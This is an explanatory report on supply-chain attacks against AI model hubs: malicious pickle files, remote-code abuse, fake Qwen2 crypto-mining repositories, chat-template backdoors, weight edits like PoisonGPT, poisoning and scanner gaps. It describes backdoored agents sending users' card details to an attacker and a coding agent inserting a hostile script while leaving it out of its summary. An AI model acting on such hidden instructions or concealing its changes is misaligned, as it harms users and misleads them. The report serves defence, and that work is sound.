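A look-alike name or an abandoned account gets an attacker's files onto someone else's computer, but the damage depends on which files the attacker has changed. Harmful code can take control of the machine before the model answers any questions. A changed chat template gives the model secret instructions without affecting the machine. Altered weights are the hardest of these changes to notice.

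### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects from a running program. It can save almost any kind of object because it stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object instead of a plain copy of its data. Python follows these instructions when a program loads the file.

One instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls it with values from the file. In a legitimate model file, the function is usually part of PyTorch and turns stored bytes back into tables of weights. But the file can name almost any function on the user's computer, including one that runs text as an operating system command. An attacker can place such a call before the instructions that load the real model. The command then runs with all the user's permissions, and the user still gets a working model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) notes that public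 warnings about this go back to 2011.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) tested how easily an outsider can add a command to an existing model. They took 10,528 files in formats they considered unsafe from popular Hugging Face repositories, added a harmless command that created a small text file, and loaded the modified files on their own machines. The command ran for 10,096 files (96%), and most of the failures happened because the test machine lacked a library the model needed. The high rate reflects the design of the formats rather than carelessness by publishers. It also overstates the danger of ONNX, one of the formats tested, because loading an ONNX file does not run the added command, and the victim has to extract the command and run it separately.

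The researchers also recorded what 12,973 model files did while loading, and found 14 malicious ones. Nine of these gave someone remote command-line access to the user's machine. The other five opened a browser window, listed the files in a folder or printed "pwnd!". These five look like the work of people trying out the technique.

Some attackers had more serious aims. Rapid7, a security company, found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control someone else's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the repository LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, which was downloaded 108 times in three days in March 2026. It contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that connected the user's machine to a server in Singapore. Even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes,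 so users could have identified this one as fake from its file size.

### How many models still use pickle

In March 2024, Casey and colleagues examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 22,834 model files in them, 59% used formats the researchers classed as unsafe. Their definition was broad and included ONNX and NumPy, a common format for tables of numbers. Pickle and the formats built on it made up about 38% of the files.

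A year later, Kellas and colleagues counted repositories instead of files. They found that 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 contained a pickle file. Many of these also offered the same weights in safetensors, which Transformers loads by default when both are present. The 21% of models that came only as pickle are more worrying. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

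*DITTO* (October 2026) gives the most recent figure, which is a count rather than a share. It found at least 8,859 pickle files in popular, recently created repositories, so publishers are still adding pickle files four years after safetensors appeared.

The share is probably lower among language models than across the hub as a whole, because most well-known language models now come in safetensors or GGUF. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, a supporter calls safetensors the de facto standard for distributing open-weight models, though supporters have a reason to exaggerate.

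### What safetensors and weights-only loading remove

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 to store weights without instructions. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), a safetensors file begins with a number giving the length of its header. The header lists each table of weights with details such as its name and number type, and the rest of the file holds the weights themselves. No part of the format can name or call a function, so the file contains nothing for a program to run. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits support this.

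The safetensors format excludes code from the weights by limiting what a file can store. A safetensors file cannot hold the model's design or the state of an unfinished training run, so the design has to come from the user's library or from Python files in the repository. An attacker can still put code into those Python files.

PyTorch offers weights-only loading for models that exist only as pickle files. In this mode, it refuses any file that names a function outside a short list of functions that are safe for rebuilding weights. The option has existed since 2022 and became the default in version 2.6.

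Weights-only loading also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that refers to a function outside the list. Users of these models must either judge whether each extra function is safe and add it to the list, or turn the protection off. Some libraries turn it off for them. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so in its ordinary loading function because its models need extra functions, so a user with the latest PyTorch can lose the protection without choosing to.

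Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce the number of refusals. It analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model to determine which functions a harmless model from that library could need, and permits only those. In a test with 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall blocked all the malicious ones and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. However, people will be tempted to switch off a tool that rejects one in five harmless models. Converting the old files to safetensors is the better long-term solution, since most users need only the weights.

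### Remote code and the trust setting

The Transformers library contains the code for many model designs. A publisher whose design is not yet in the library can include Python files that define it and point Transformers to them with an `auto_map` entry in the configuration file. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true.

This permission lets the Python files do anything the user can, including reading private documents, connecting to the internet and starting other programs. The files run before the library reads any weights, so a repository can attack its users without containing a model. JFrog found this method in the fake Llama model that an AI agent built in November 2026. ThreatRoundup reports that the program sent the stolen passwords and keys to Hugging Face itself. A company firewall that allows model downloads might well have let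 this traffic through.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, measured how many models come with such files:

| Hub | Share with remote code | Number with remote code | Repositories examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | about 69,000 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | about 193,000 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | about 2.1 million |

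Text generation models account for 64.4% of the Hugging Face models with remote code, so users of language models encounter remote code more often than its low overall share suggests. The number of new repositories with remote code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025.

The researchers also ran security scanners over the code, but the results provide little evidence about attacks. One scanner flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, and about 78% of its findings were assert statements, a common and usually harmless way for programmers to check their own work. Another scanner, which searches for known malware, mostly matched a pattern for a 3D graphics format.

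Many programmers misunderstand what the setting permits. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about it and its equivalent in PyTorch's own model collection. Some people thought it only let the library load descriptive information about a model, and others confused it with choosing a version. The second mistake is dangerous because a programmer who reads and approves the Python files but does not pin the version has also approved whatever the publisher uploads next.

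On 4 June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run code during normal loading, even when the user had set trust_remote_code to false (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026). *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists the vulnerable versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. People who had followed Hugging Face's security advice were exposed, and safetensors would not have protected them because the attack did not use the weights. The safest way to try an unfamiliar model is therefore on a machine that holds no passwords or keys and has no internet connection.

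### Thirty-one fake Qwen2 models

In autumn 2026, Pluto Security uncovered a campaign that used fake Qwen2 test models to attack through remote code alone. Antipov reports that the attacker targeted GPU servers that used Xinference and GPUStack, two programs for running models on one's own hardware. Such servers are valuable to attackers because their GPUs can also mine cryptocurrency.

The script in MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, the most popular of the repositories, disguised its mining program as a Linux system process. The miner restarted whenever someone stopped it. The script also removed mining programs that other criminals had installed, so that the attacker had the hardware to themselves. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

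Pluto's researchers discovered the first wave of repositories through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. After the hubs removed the first accounts, the attacker returned with a second wave. A later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server and anything else running on it.

The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total. Of these, 28,412 were for qwen2-tiny, so the other thirty averaged about 120 each. Hugging Face's automatic checks did not flag qwen2-tiny, and a copy under the account htt0118 was still online when Antipov's article appeared on 31 October.

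Pluto attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking criminal who wanted money. Its evidence is the simplified Chinese comments in the code, the servers at Alibaba Cloud and the attacker's working hours. None of this identifies a person, and someone else could have written comments in Chinese or rented servers from Alibaba.

Deleting the miner from an affected server is not enough, because a backdoor may remain and the attacker may have copied passwords or keys. Antipov relays advice to check the whole system for signs of a break-in and replace every credential it could reach.

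Checking whether the model should need remote code would have protected most of the victims. The Transformers library has included the code for the Qwen2 architecture since early 2024, so a genuine Qwen2 model does not need remote code. If loading a model with a well-established architecture requires permission to run remote code, the user should find out why before granting it.

### How a chat template adds secret instructions

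The chat template turns a conversation into the text that the model reads. It also inserts the system prompt, in which whoever runs the model sets rules for it. Models learn in training to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages.

Most templates are small programs in a language called Jinja2, which can test conditions and combine pieces of text. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used these ordinary features to build a backdoor without touching the weights. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m. The altered template T′ works like this:

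T′(m) = p + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here p is the attacker's instruction, which the template places before the real system prompt. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so testing with ordinary questions cannot distinguish them. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

The attack suits GGUF particularly well because users expect GGUF files to come from strangers. Developers usually release their models at full precision, and volunteers shrink them into the GGUF versions that people run at home. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, but the files contained only 3,130 different templates, few enough for a team of people to read.

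The researchers tested the attack on 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions in four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger "please answer precisely". The secret instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers.

| Model family | Correct with the original template, no trigger | Correct with the altered template and trigger |
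|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen | 91% | 25% |
| Mistral | 86% | 16% |
| Aya Expanse | 95% | 7% |
| Gemma | 93% | 7% |
| Phi | 89% | 20% |
| Average | 90% | 15% |

Neither the trigger nor the altered template changed the accuracy much on its own. The wrong answers were believable. For example, one triggered model replied that Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become a medical doctor, when in fact he had wanted him to become a priest. Users who ask a model for precision are likely to rely on its answer.

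In a second experiment, the trigger was "include references if relevant" and the instruction was to add the attacker's web address to the reply. The models did so in about 90% of cases when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a part of the reply that a web page would not display, and 67% when it had to be encoded. No model produced the address without the trigger.

The researchers then repeated their tests with three of the models in four inference engines (programs that run models): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. On average, success rates in the other three engines differed from those in llama.cpp by less than five percentage points. Every engine runs the template before the model receives the conversation, so switching engines is no defence.

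*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that classify text. Its template also inserts the secret instruction into the system prompt, and the attacker does not have to train anything.

Criminals now use the method too. The malicious GGUF files that Düzgün found in November 2026 had templates that made models print harmful commands or tell coding agents to run them.

### When the model can act

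A secret instruction does more damage if the model can use tools. Fogel and colleagues ran an altered Qwen3 model in browser-use, a popular program that lets a language model operate a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The labels for the card number and security code on the checkout page triggered the template, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally.

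The other demonstration used OpenHands, a program for coding agents. When the user typed "make it production ready", the agent improved the web application it had written and also added a line that loaded a script from the researchers' server. Its summary of the changes did not mention that line. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application, so this attack can reach people who have never downloaded a model.

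These demonstrations involved only a few trials, but the researchers also measured the attack on two standard sets of agent tasks. In the first, AgentDojo, the trigger made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of cases, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate was below 1% for all three models.

The researchers attribute Qwen3's low rate to the way it reasons before acting, not to caution. In most failures, the model either thought only about the user's task or ran out of space before it had finished reasoning. Running out of space is a technical accident, but keeping to the user's task does give some protection, even if the model never recognises the attack. Larger reasoning models could have higher or lower rates.

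Defences against prompt injection, in which harmful instructions arrive in a web page or email, had little effect. They mark outside text as untrusted, but the template places its instruction among the trusted ones. In the second collection, Agent Security Bench, a stern warning in the prompt lowered Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

A developer can defend against the attack more easily by comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's original publisher released, because the extra lines stand out. Fogel and colleagues object that many companies modify templates for good reasons, so a hub that ran this check on every model would raise too many false alarms. But a team that uses only a handful of models can read the differences itself, or discard the bundled template and use the original.

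Users also have to keep their software up to date. In 2024, llama-cpp-python, a library that runs GGUF models, had a flaw that let a template run code on the user's computer. Its developers fixed this by restricting what templates can do, but templates can still add text to a conversation, which is their purpose.

### Altered weights

Attackers can also put the secret behaviour into the weights. Fogel and colleagues compare their attack with Virtual Prompt Injection, an earlier method in which the attacker trains a model on examples so that, whenever the trigger appears, it behaves as though someone had added a particular instruction to the prompt. This training leaves no written instruction for a careful user to find, as there would be in an altered template.

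Mithril Security, a French company, gave an early demonstration in July 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon. Mithril then published the altered model on Hugging Face as EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B, with one letter missing from the publisher's name.

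Mithril did not have to retrain the model. It used ROME, a method that researchers had developed to study where language models store facts. ROME changes one table of weights, W, in one layer of the network. That layer receives a list of numbers k, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by W. ROME adds a small correction to the table, which changes the layer's output as follows:

new output = Wk + u(v · k)

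The list v describes the subject of the fact, and the number v · k measures how closely the current text matches that subject. The list u pushes the model towards the new answer. For a question about the first moon landing, v · k is close to 1 and the push takes full effect. For most other questions, v · k is close to 0 and the model answers as before.

This is why a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, did not expose PoisonGPT. Mithril compared the altered model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. A question about the moon landing would have revealed the change, but a tester would have had to think of asking it.

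Backdoors with an arbitrary trigger are even harder to find by testing. If one question in a 10,000-question benchmark happens to contain the trigger, the wrong answer lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that answers 80% of such questions correctly, the statistical uncertainty is about 0.4 points, forty times as much. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

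Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. A company that downloads a backdoored model and adapts it to its own work may therefore keep the backdoor.

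An outsider who wants to backdoor an honest publisher's model through its training data needs to plant only a little text. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues reported that about 250 planted documents, which anyone could publish as web pages, were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not need more planted documents, even though they were trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models write nonsense after the trigger, so a backdoor more useful to an attacker might need more documents.

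### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Researchers have begun to find some backdoors without knowing the trigger. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests phrases from them as possible triggers. It checks for unusual patterns in the model's output and in its attention, the part of the network that determines which words to take into account. The method recovered working triggers from several kinds of model.

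This is much faster than guessing phrases, but whether it works depends on how the attacker changed the model. PoisonGPT's false fact came from a direct edit, not from training examples that the model could memorise, so the scanner would probably miss it. Microsoft's method also needs access to the weights, which users of a downloaded model have but customers of an online service do not. A clean result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a recovered trigger proves that the backdoor exists.

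Attackers who want money quickly have little reason to alter a model's weights when a short script can steal passwords or start a cryptocurrency miner. Altering weights makes more sense for someone who wants to influence what a model says for months, or to weaken the code it writes for a particular company. Such an attacker would avoid attention, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none.

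Users can detect altered weights by comparing hashes, without finding the trigger, but only for files that are supposed to be exact copies of the developer's. Legitimately converting a model or training it further also changes its hash, so users cannot tell from the hash alone whether the publisher changed anything else.

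## What model hubs check and what they miss

Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, but not whether they are harmful. Most users leave that check to the hub. Hugging Face scans uploads after publishing them, and most of its scanners search for program code. These scanners have flagged thousands of harmless models, while antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026.

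### Which scanners examine an upload

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit to a repository starts a scan of its files with ClamAV, a free antivirus program. The result can take a few minutes. A file has no badge if its scan is pending or has failed, so users can't judge a file's safety from a missing badge.

ClamAV is one of five scanners whose results Hugging Face has added to its pages:

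| Scanner | Provider | What it searches for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Cisco | Patterns of known malware, and dangerous instructions in pickle-based model files |
| Picklescan | Hugging Face and Microsoft | Functions in pickle files that are on a list of dangerous ones |
| Guardian | Protect AI, since October 2024 | Any way in which a model file could run code |
| JFrog's scanner | JFrog, since March 2025 | Code in model files that does something harmful |
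| VirusTotal | VirusTotal, since October 2025 | Detections by many antivirus programs |

Guardian flags any code in a model, because attackers can disguise a harmful script as a harmless one. JFrog's scanner instead extracts the code, translates it into readable form and analyzes it to determine what it does. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog does this to reduce false alarms, since "code contained within model weights is not always malicious".

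Five clean results are weaker evidence than they appear because the scanners overlap. Cisco notes that ClamAV is also one of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal. When it announced the partnership, VirusTotal (2025) said it was adding Picklescan and ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner. An attack missing from one program's list may therefore pass several checks at once.

### A warning does not stop a download

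When a scanner marks a file as unsafe, Hugging Face shows visitors a message and advises the owner to remove the file. The documentation does not mention blocking downloads of the file.

Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reported in 2024 that a program could download and load a flagged model without any warning. At the time, Hugging Face wrote in its documentation that it was "your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe". The newer VirusTotal results also appear when someone browses a file on the website, so they don't help when a server fetches a model automatically or a coding agent picks one by name.

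Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, in about 8 milliseconds each. At that speed, a download function could look up a model's scan result before fetching several gigabytes, and the user would not notice the delay.

JFrog, Protect AI and Cisco sell products that add the download block Hugging Face lacks. These products stop a company's employees from downloading models that the vendors' scanners flag as dangerous. The vendors also publish much of the research on how well Hugging Face's own checks work, and they have a commercial reason to find fault with those checks.

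### Hundreds of thousands of issues, few confirmed attacks

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and recorded 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, an average of about seven per flagged model. Its scanner, Guardian, records an issue whenever a model can run code, whatever the code does, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless cites these figures as a sign that the problem of malicious models has grown.

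The published counts differ so much because they measure different things:

| Source and date | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | Models with code that behaves maliciously, including demonstrations | 91 of 705,991 models (0.013%) |
| Protect AI, 2024 | Models that can run code when loaded or used | 3,354 of more than 400,000 models (about 0.8%) |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with at least one unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 models in 1.41 million repositories (about 3.7%) |
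| Düzgün, November 2026 | Malicious GGUF models | 5 among 226,310 GGUF repositories (0.002%) |

Nobody can read a trend from these rows, since no two of them use the same definition.

The count by Zhao and colleagues comes from MalHug, a detector they ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside the Chinese financial company Ant Group. MalHug extracts code from model files and from the scripts that load datasets. It then checks whether data can flow from a sensitive source, such as the computer's password settings, to a dangerous destination, such as a network connection. It also searches for known patterns, such as the commands of a reverse shell. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

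Of the 91 malicious models, 76 used pickle or a related format. The other 15 were models for the Keras library that used Lambda layers, which can contain Python code. Nine dataset scripts were also malicious, and one stole passwords from the Chrome browser. Some of the 91 models were researchers' harmless demonstrations, although it was not always clear which. Ten came from an account called star23, which labelled them "for research use", but loading them opened connections to servers in several countries.

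MalHug also shows why simpler scanners raise so many false alarms. The Python function getattr fetches part of an object by name. An image model may use it to fetch its own prediction function, but an attacker could use it to fetch one that runs system commands. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr in model files. Hugging Face's rules classed them all as unsafe, but the researchers found no malicious use when they checked what the function was fetching.

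JFrog (2025) came to a similar conclusion. Its researchers analysed all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scan had marked as unsafe and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. Another 28,000 models, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, had the milder label "suspicious". JFrog was promoting a competing scanner, so there is reason for some caution about the 96% figure, but Zhao and colleagues had no such product.

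Scanners sometimes flag files for reasons unrelated to their contents. In the forum thread *Why our dataset have unsafe files?*, a publisher of compressed text complained that Hugging Face had marked 267 files as unsafe. The scan listed the virus as "Can't write to file ERROR". After staff repeated the scan, the number fell to 27, and the publisher insisted that those files also contained only text.

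### Attacks that pass the scanners

Protect AI's 2024 study also found that 1,347 (40%) of the 3,354 models that could run code were not marked unsafe on Hugging Face. Hugging Face missed most of these because, at the time, it scanned only pickle files for dangerous code. The later partnerships have probably closed much of this gap.

Picklescan's more lasting weakness is its reliance on a list of dangerous functions. The security company Checkmarx, cited by ReversingLabs, found functions that can run code but were not on the list. ReversingLabs itself found malicious pickle files that were broken partway through, which Picklescan could not examine properly. A harmful instruction near the beginning of such a file runs before Python reaches the damage. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that, for one of the models, Protect AI and ClamAV found no problem and Picklescan apparently did not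 recognise the file as a pickle. The model looked like a test of the technique.

An attacker can also keep the harmful part in a second repository. JFrog describes a model, zpbrent/transfo-xl, that Hugging Face marked as safe. Loading it downloaded a second, malicious model from the same account. To catch this, a scanner that examines one repository at a time has to recognise that the first model fetches the second, and then check the second too.

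Malware scans may also miss large files. In the forum thread *ClamAV*, a user who had found that ClamAV cannot scan files over 2 GB asked how Hugging Face handles larger models. The July 2026 version of *Malware Scanning* says that every file is scanned and mentions no limit. However, KIberblick wrote in November that, according to the documentation, Hugging Face scans only files smaller than 2 GB. If so, ClamAV skips most of the weights that users of language models download. A model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per parameter.

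### The GGUF scan of November 2026

Zhao and colleagues had classified GGUF as a format with no known way to inject code, and MalHug did not examine it. Düzgün set out to check GGUF files across all of Hugging Face and published the results through Malspark, a security project.

The scan on 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). Their weights came to 2.56 petabytes, about fourteen times as much data as Zhao and colleagues had analysed. Düzgün avoided downloading the weights by requesting only the beginning and end of each file. This was possible because a GGUF file begins with a header that includes the chat template and records where the weights end. The scanning program read 572,184 templates without running them. Düzgün then checked the suspicious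 results by hand and removed security tests and research samples, which left five models from two accounts.

Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, supplies several of the dates:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened | Total downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid publishes three identical models whose templates target coding agents | |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models with a trojan at the end of each file and harmless templates | |
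| 26 | Mir2k changes both templates, twice; Düzgün scans the hub | 1,502 |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with all five models still online | 2,428 |
| 28 | Hugging Face has disabled all five for breaching its content policy | 2,807 |
| 29 | A copy of one timdedid model is still available from Ollama | |

The downloads rose by more than half between the scan and the report, almost entirely because of Mir2k's two models. Nobody has shown who the downloaders were, though after 27 November some were presumably investigating the attack.

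A hub that checked templates only at upload would have missed Mir2k's harmful instruction, which was added up to four days later. Mir2k also kept revising the attack while the models were online. ThreatRoundup reports that the first version of the command looked for the model file in one folder, and that the second, about nine hours later, searched the user's whole profile.

Hugging Face scans again after every commit, so it had another chance to catch the change on 26 November, but its scanners had little to recognise. One trojan was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for, and the other was followed by half a megabyte of filler. The new templates contained ordinary text and did not themselves attack the computer. JFrog includes GGUF among the formats it scans, but its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a search for code that runs while a model loads,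 and loading Mir2k's models ran no such code.

A simple check of file structure would have detected Mir2k's files on the first day, because they continued past the last weight declared in their headers, by more than 11 MB in the uncompressed case. Programs that run GGUF models ignore these extra bytes. The safetensors loader already rejects files longer than their headers declare, and Düzgün wants hubs and GGUF programs to do the same.

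The scan found five malicious models, but its method could have missed others. It read only the two ends of each file, so it could not detect altered weights or data hidden among them. Düzgün showed in the lab that data can be hidden in blocks of weights that the program multiplies by zero, so their contents don't affect the model. The scan also covered only GGUF files, not pickle files or remote code, so it would not have counted the fake Qwen2 models that installed cryptocurrency miners. It would also have missed models that Hugging Face had already removed or that attackers activated after the scan.

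Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* considers a legitimate, working GGUF file whose template subtly influences the model's answers. A scanner can find an instruction to recommend one company's products, but a person has to decide whether it is an attack or part of that company's own customer service model.

### How quickly malicious models disappear

Two days before Düzgün's scan, Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories of the AI agent that had published a fake Llama model. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog identified the agent as ARTEX, an AI system for attacking computers, running on GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

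Only two of the 13 repositories held the program for stealing passwords. Nine contained faulty files that the agent was using to test how a library loads tokenizers, and the last two were meant to receive stolen data. When JFrog looked, those two held nothing except data the agent had accidentally taken from itself.

The agent's first model had the program in both its Python files and two pickle files. The second, mistral-7b-utterance, had no pickle files, which may be why Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The agent ran its first test 14 seconds after the first upload, probably before any scan of the files could have finished.

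Hugging Face removed these repositories within roughly a day once they were reported. Düzgün reported Mir2k's first model and timdedid's, which stayed online for up to six days and about a week, respectively. HiddenLayer reported the fake Privacy Filter 13 days after the same attacker had uploaded six other malicious repositories.

In these cases, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the attacks, and outside researchers noticed them first. The cases may reflect unfairly on Hugging Face, since models that its own staff remove without outside help rarely make the news. Without figures from the company, outsiders can't tell how many such models there are.

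### False alarms on a hub with three million models

Even an excellent scanner produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hub has n repositories, of which m are malicious. The scanner detects a share d of the malicious ones and wrongly flags a share f of the others. Then:

share of alerts that are real = dm / (dm + f(n − m))

Suppose a scanner checked the 3,273,389 repositories from November 2026, found all five malicious models and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 3,273 false alarms, so only one alert in roughly 650 would be real.

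The true number of malicious models was almost certainly above five. If they were as common as in the count by Zhao and colleagues, there would be about 420 of them, and 11% of the alerts would be real. Even at that higher rate, a user who saw an alert would be right to think that the model was probably harmless. JFrog warns that users learn to ignore the labels. One of its examples is MustEr/vgg16_light, which Hugging Face labelled only "suspicious". The model contained code that opened the Windows calculator, a standard way to demonstrate that an attacker could run any program.

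A hub is better placed than its users to deal with these alerts. At ten minutes each, one person could review 3,273 of them in about 14 weeks. But the work never ends because every new commit can trigger another alert, and the reviewer has to check each one with the same care.

Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce the false alarms to about three if their errors were independent, but two scanners that both flag getattr will raise the same false alarms. The rule would also miss every attack that only one of them can detect.

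Narrower checks are more promising. The rule against extra bytes at the end of a GGUF file applies to only 226,310 repositories, where the same 0.1% error rate would produce about 226 false alarms. Publishers have little legitimate reason to break this rule. A hub could also combine weak signs, such as a new account, a famous model name and a request to run remote code. Each condition excludes many harmless models, so the remaining alerts deserve more attention.

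### Ollama, ModelScope and the cloud catalogues

Removing a model from one hub does not remove it from the others. Ollama's library had a copy of timdedid's model under the same account name, and Faisal found the copy's harmful template intact after Hugging Face had disabled the original. If hubs shared the hashes of files they remove, Ollama could compare hashes automatically, as KIberblick did by hand. An attacker could evade this check by changing a single byte, but timdedid had not done so.

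ModelScope also removes malicious accounts after reports, as it did with the accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models. According to figures from Siddiq and colleagues, remote code is more than twice as common on ModelScope as on Hugging Face, so a scanner that flagged all of it would raise proportionally more false alarms.

Cloud catalogues are easier to check because their operators choose which models to include. Microsoft's staff have far fewer models to examine in their catalogue than Hugging Face has on its hub. Google's daily search for orphaned models checks only the publisher's account, not the contents of the files.

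Ant Group's arrangement gives a company the most control. MalHug scanned the files in Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face on Ant Group's own machines, and a company with such a copy can keep a model from its employees until the scan finishes. Few organisations can afford to copy hundreds of thousands of models, but most need only a few dozen.

### Should hubs review models before publishing them?

If a hub held each upload until someone approved it, users would no longer be the first to run a new malicious file. The strongest argument for requiring approval is that warnings reach few of the people and programs that need them. At present, an attack can succeed in the minutes before a scan finishes or the days before a researcher happens to look at the file.

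Reviewing every model by hand is unrealistic. When Hugging Face had nearly 1.9 million models, Cisco wrote that a new one arrived every seven seconds on average. That is more than 12,000 a day. At ten minutes per model, the hub would need over 250 reviewers working eight hours a day, including weekends, and they would also have to review later changes. A reviewer who read only the template might have approved Mir2k's first upload.

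Reviewing models before publication would also reduce the benefits of open publishing. Volunteers often convert a new model to run on home computers within hours of its release, and researchers share unfinished versions that no one would take ten minutes to review. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, presents the company's scanning as a way to help people "adopt AI with confidence", which fits a policy of informing users and letting them choose.

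Reviewers would also have to decide which models are acceptable, a much more contentious question than whether a file contains a trojan. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosts thousands without safety training, and questions how the hub applies its content policy. George Kurtz, who heads the security company CrowdStrike, calls such models "certainly problematic", though many of their users would disagree. If Nvidia, which publishes its own models, completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it would be deciding when its competitors' models could appear.

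A hub could avoid most of these difficulties by holding for review only uploads with new remote code or a template it had not seen before, since these can do more than supply weights. A model in safetensors with a known template and no Python files could appear at once. New repositories with remote code peaked at 4,898 in a month, or about 160 a day, which four people could review at ten minutes each. New templates would add little work, since most GGUF files reuse one of the few thousand that Fogel and colleagues counted.

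The same rule would have to apply to every later commit, and to established publishers as well as new ones, because attackers steal accounts. Honest publishers of unusual models would have to wait, sometimes over a weekend, and some would move to a hub with looser rules. Stopping scripts that steal passwords seems worth these drawbacks, though the rule would do nothing about altered weights.

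## Pinning, hashing and signing model files

A scanner looks for signs of harm in files that nobody has examined yet. Once a team has examined a model and decided to use it, the team has the easier task of using pinning, hashes and signatures to make sure that every later download delivers the same files.

### Pinning a model to one commit

Suppose a programmer tests Larkfield/Heron-7B in March and adds the hash of its newest commit to the code that downloads it. In June, Larkfield gives up its account, and a stranger registers the name and uploads a different Heron-7B. The programmer's code still requests the March commit, which the stranger's repository doesn't contain, so the hub returns an error and the program stops.

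The stranger could copy Larkfield's whole history into the new repository, restoring the March commit. But the hash depends on the contents of the files, so the programmer would receive Larkfield's original model. Nobody knows a practical way to make different files that match an existing commit hash.

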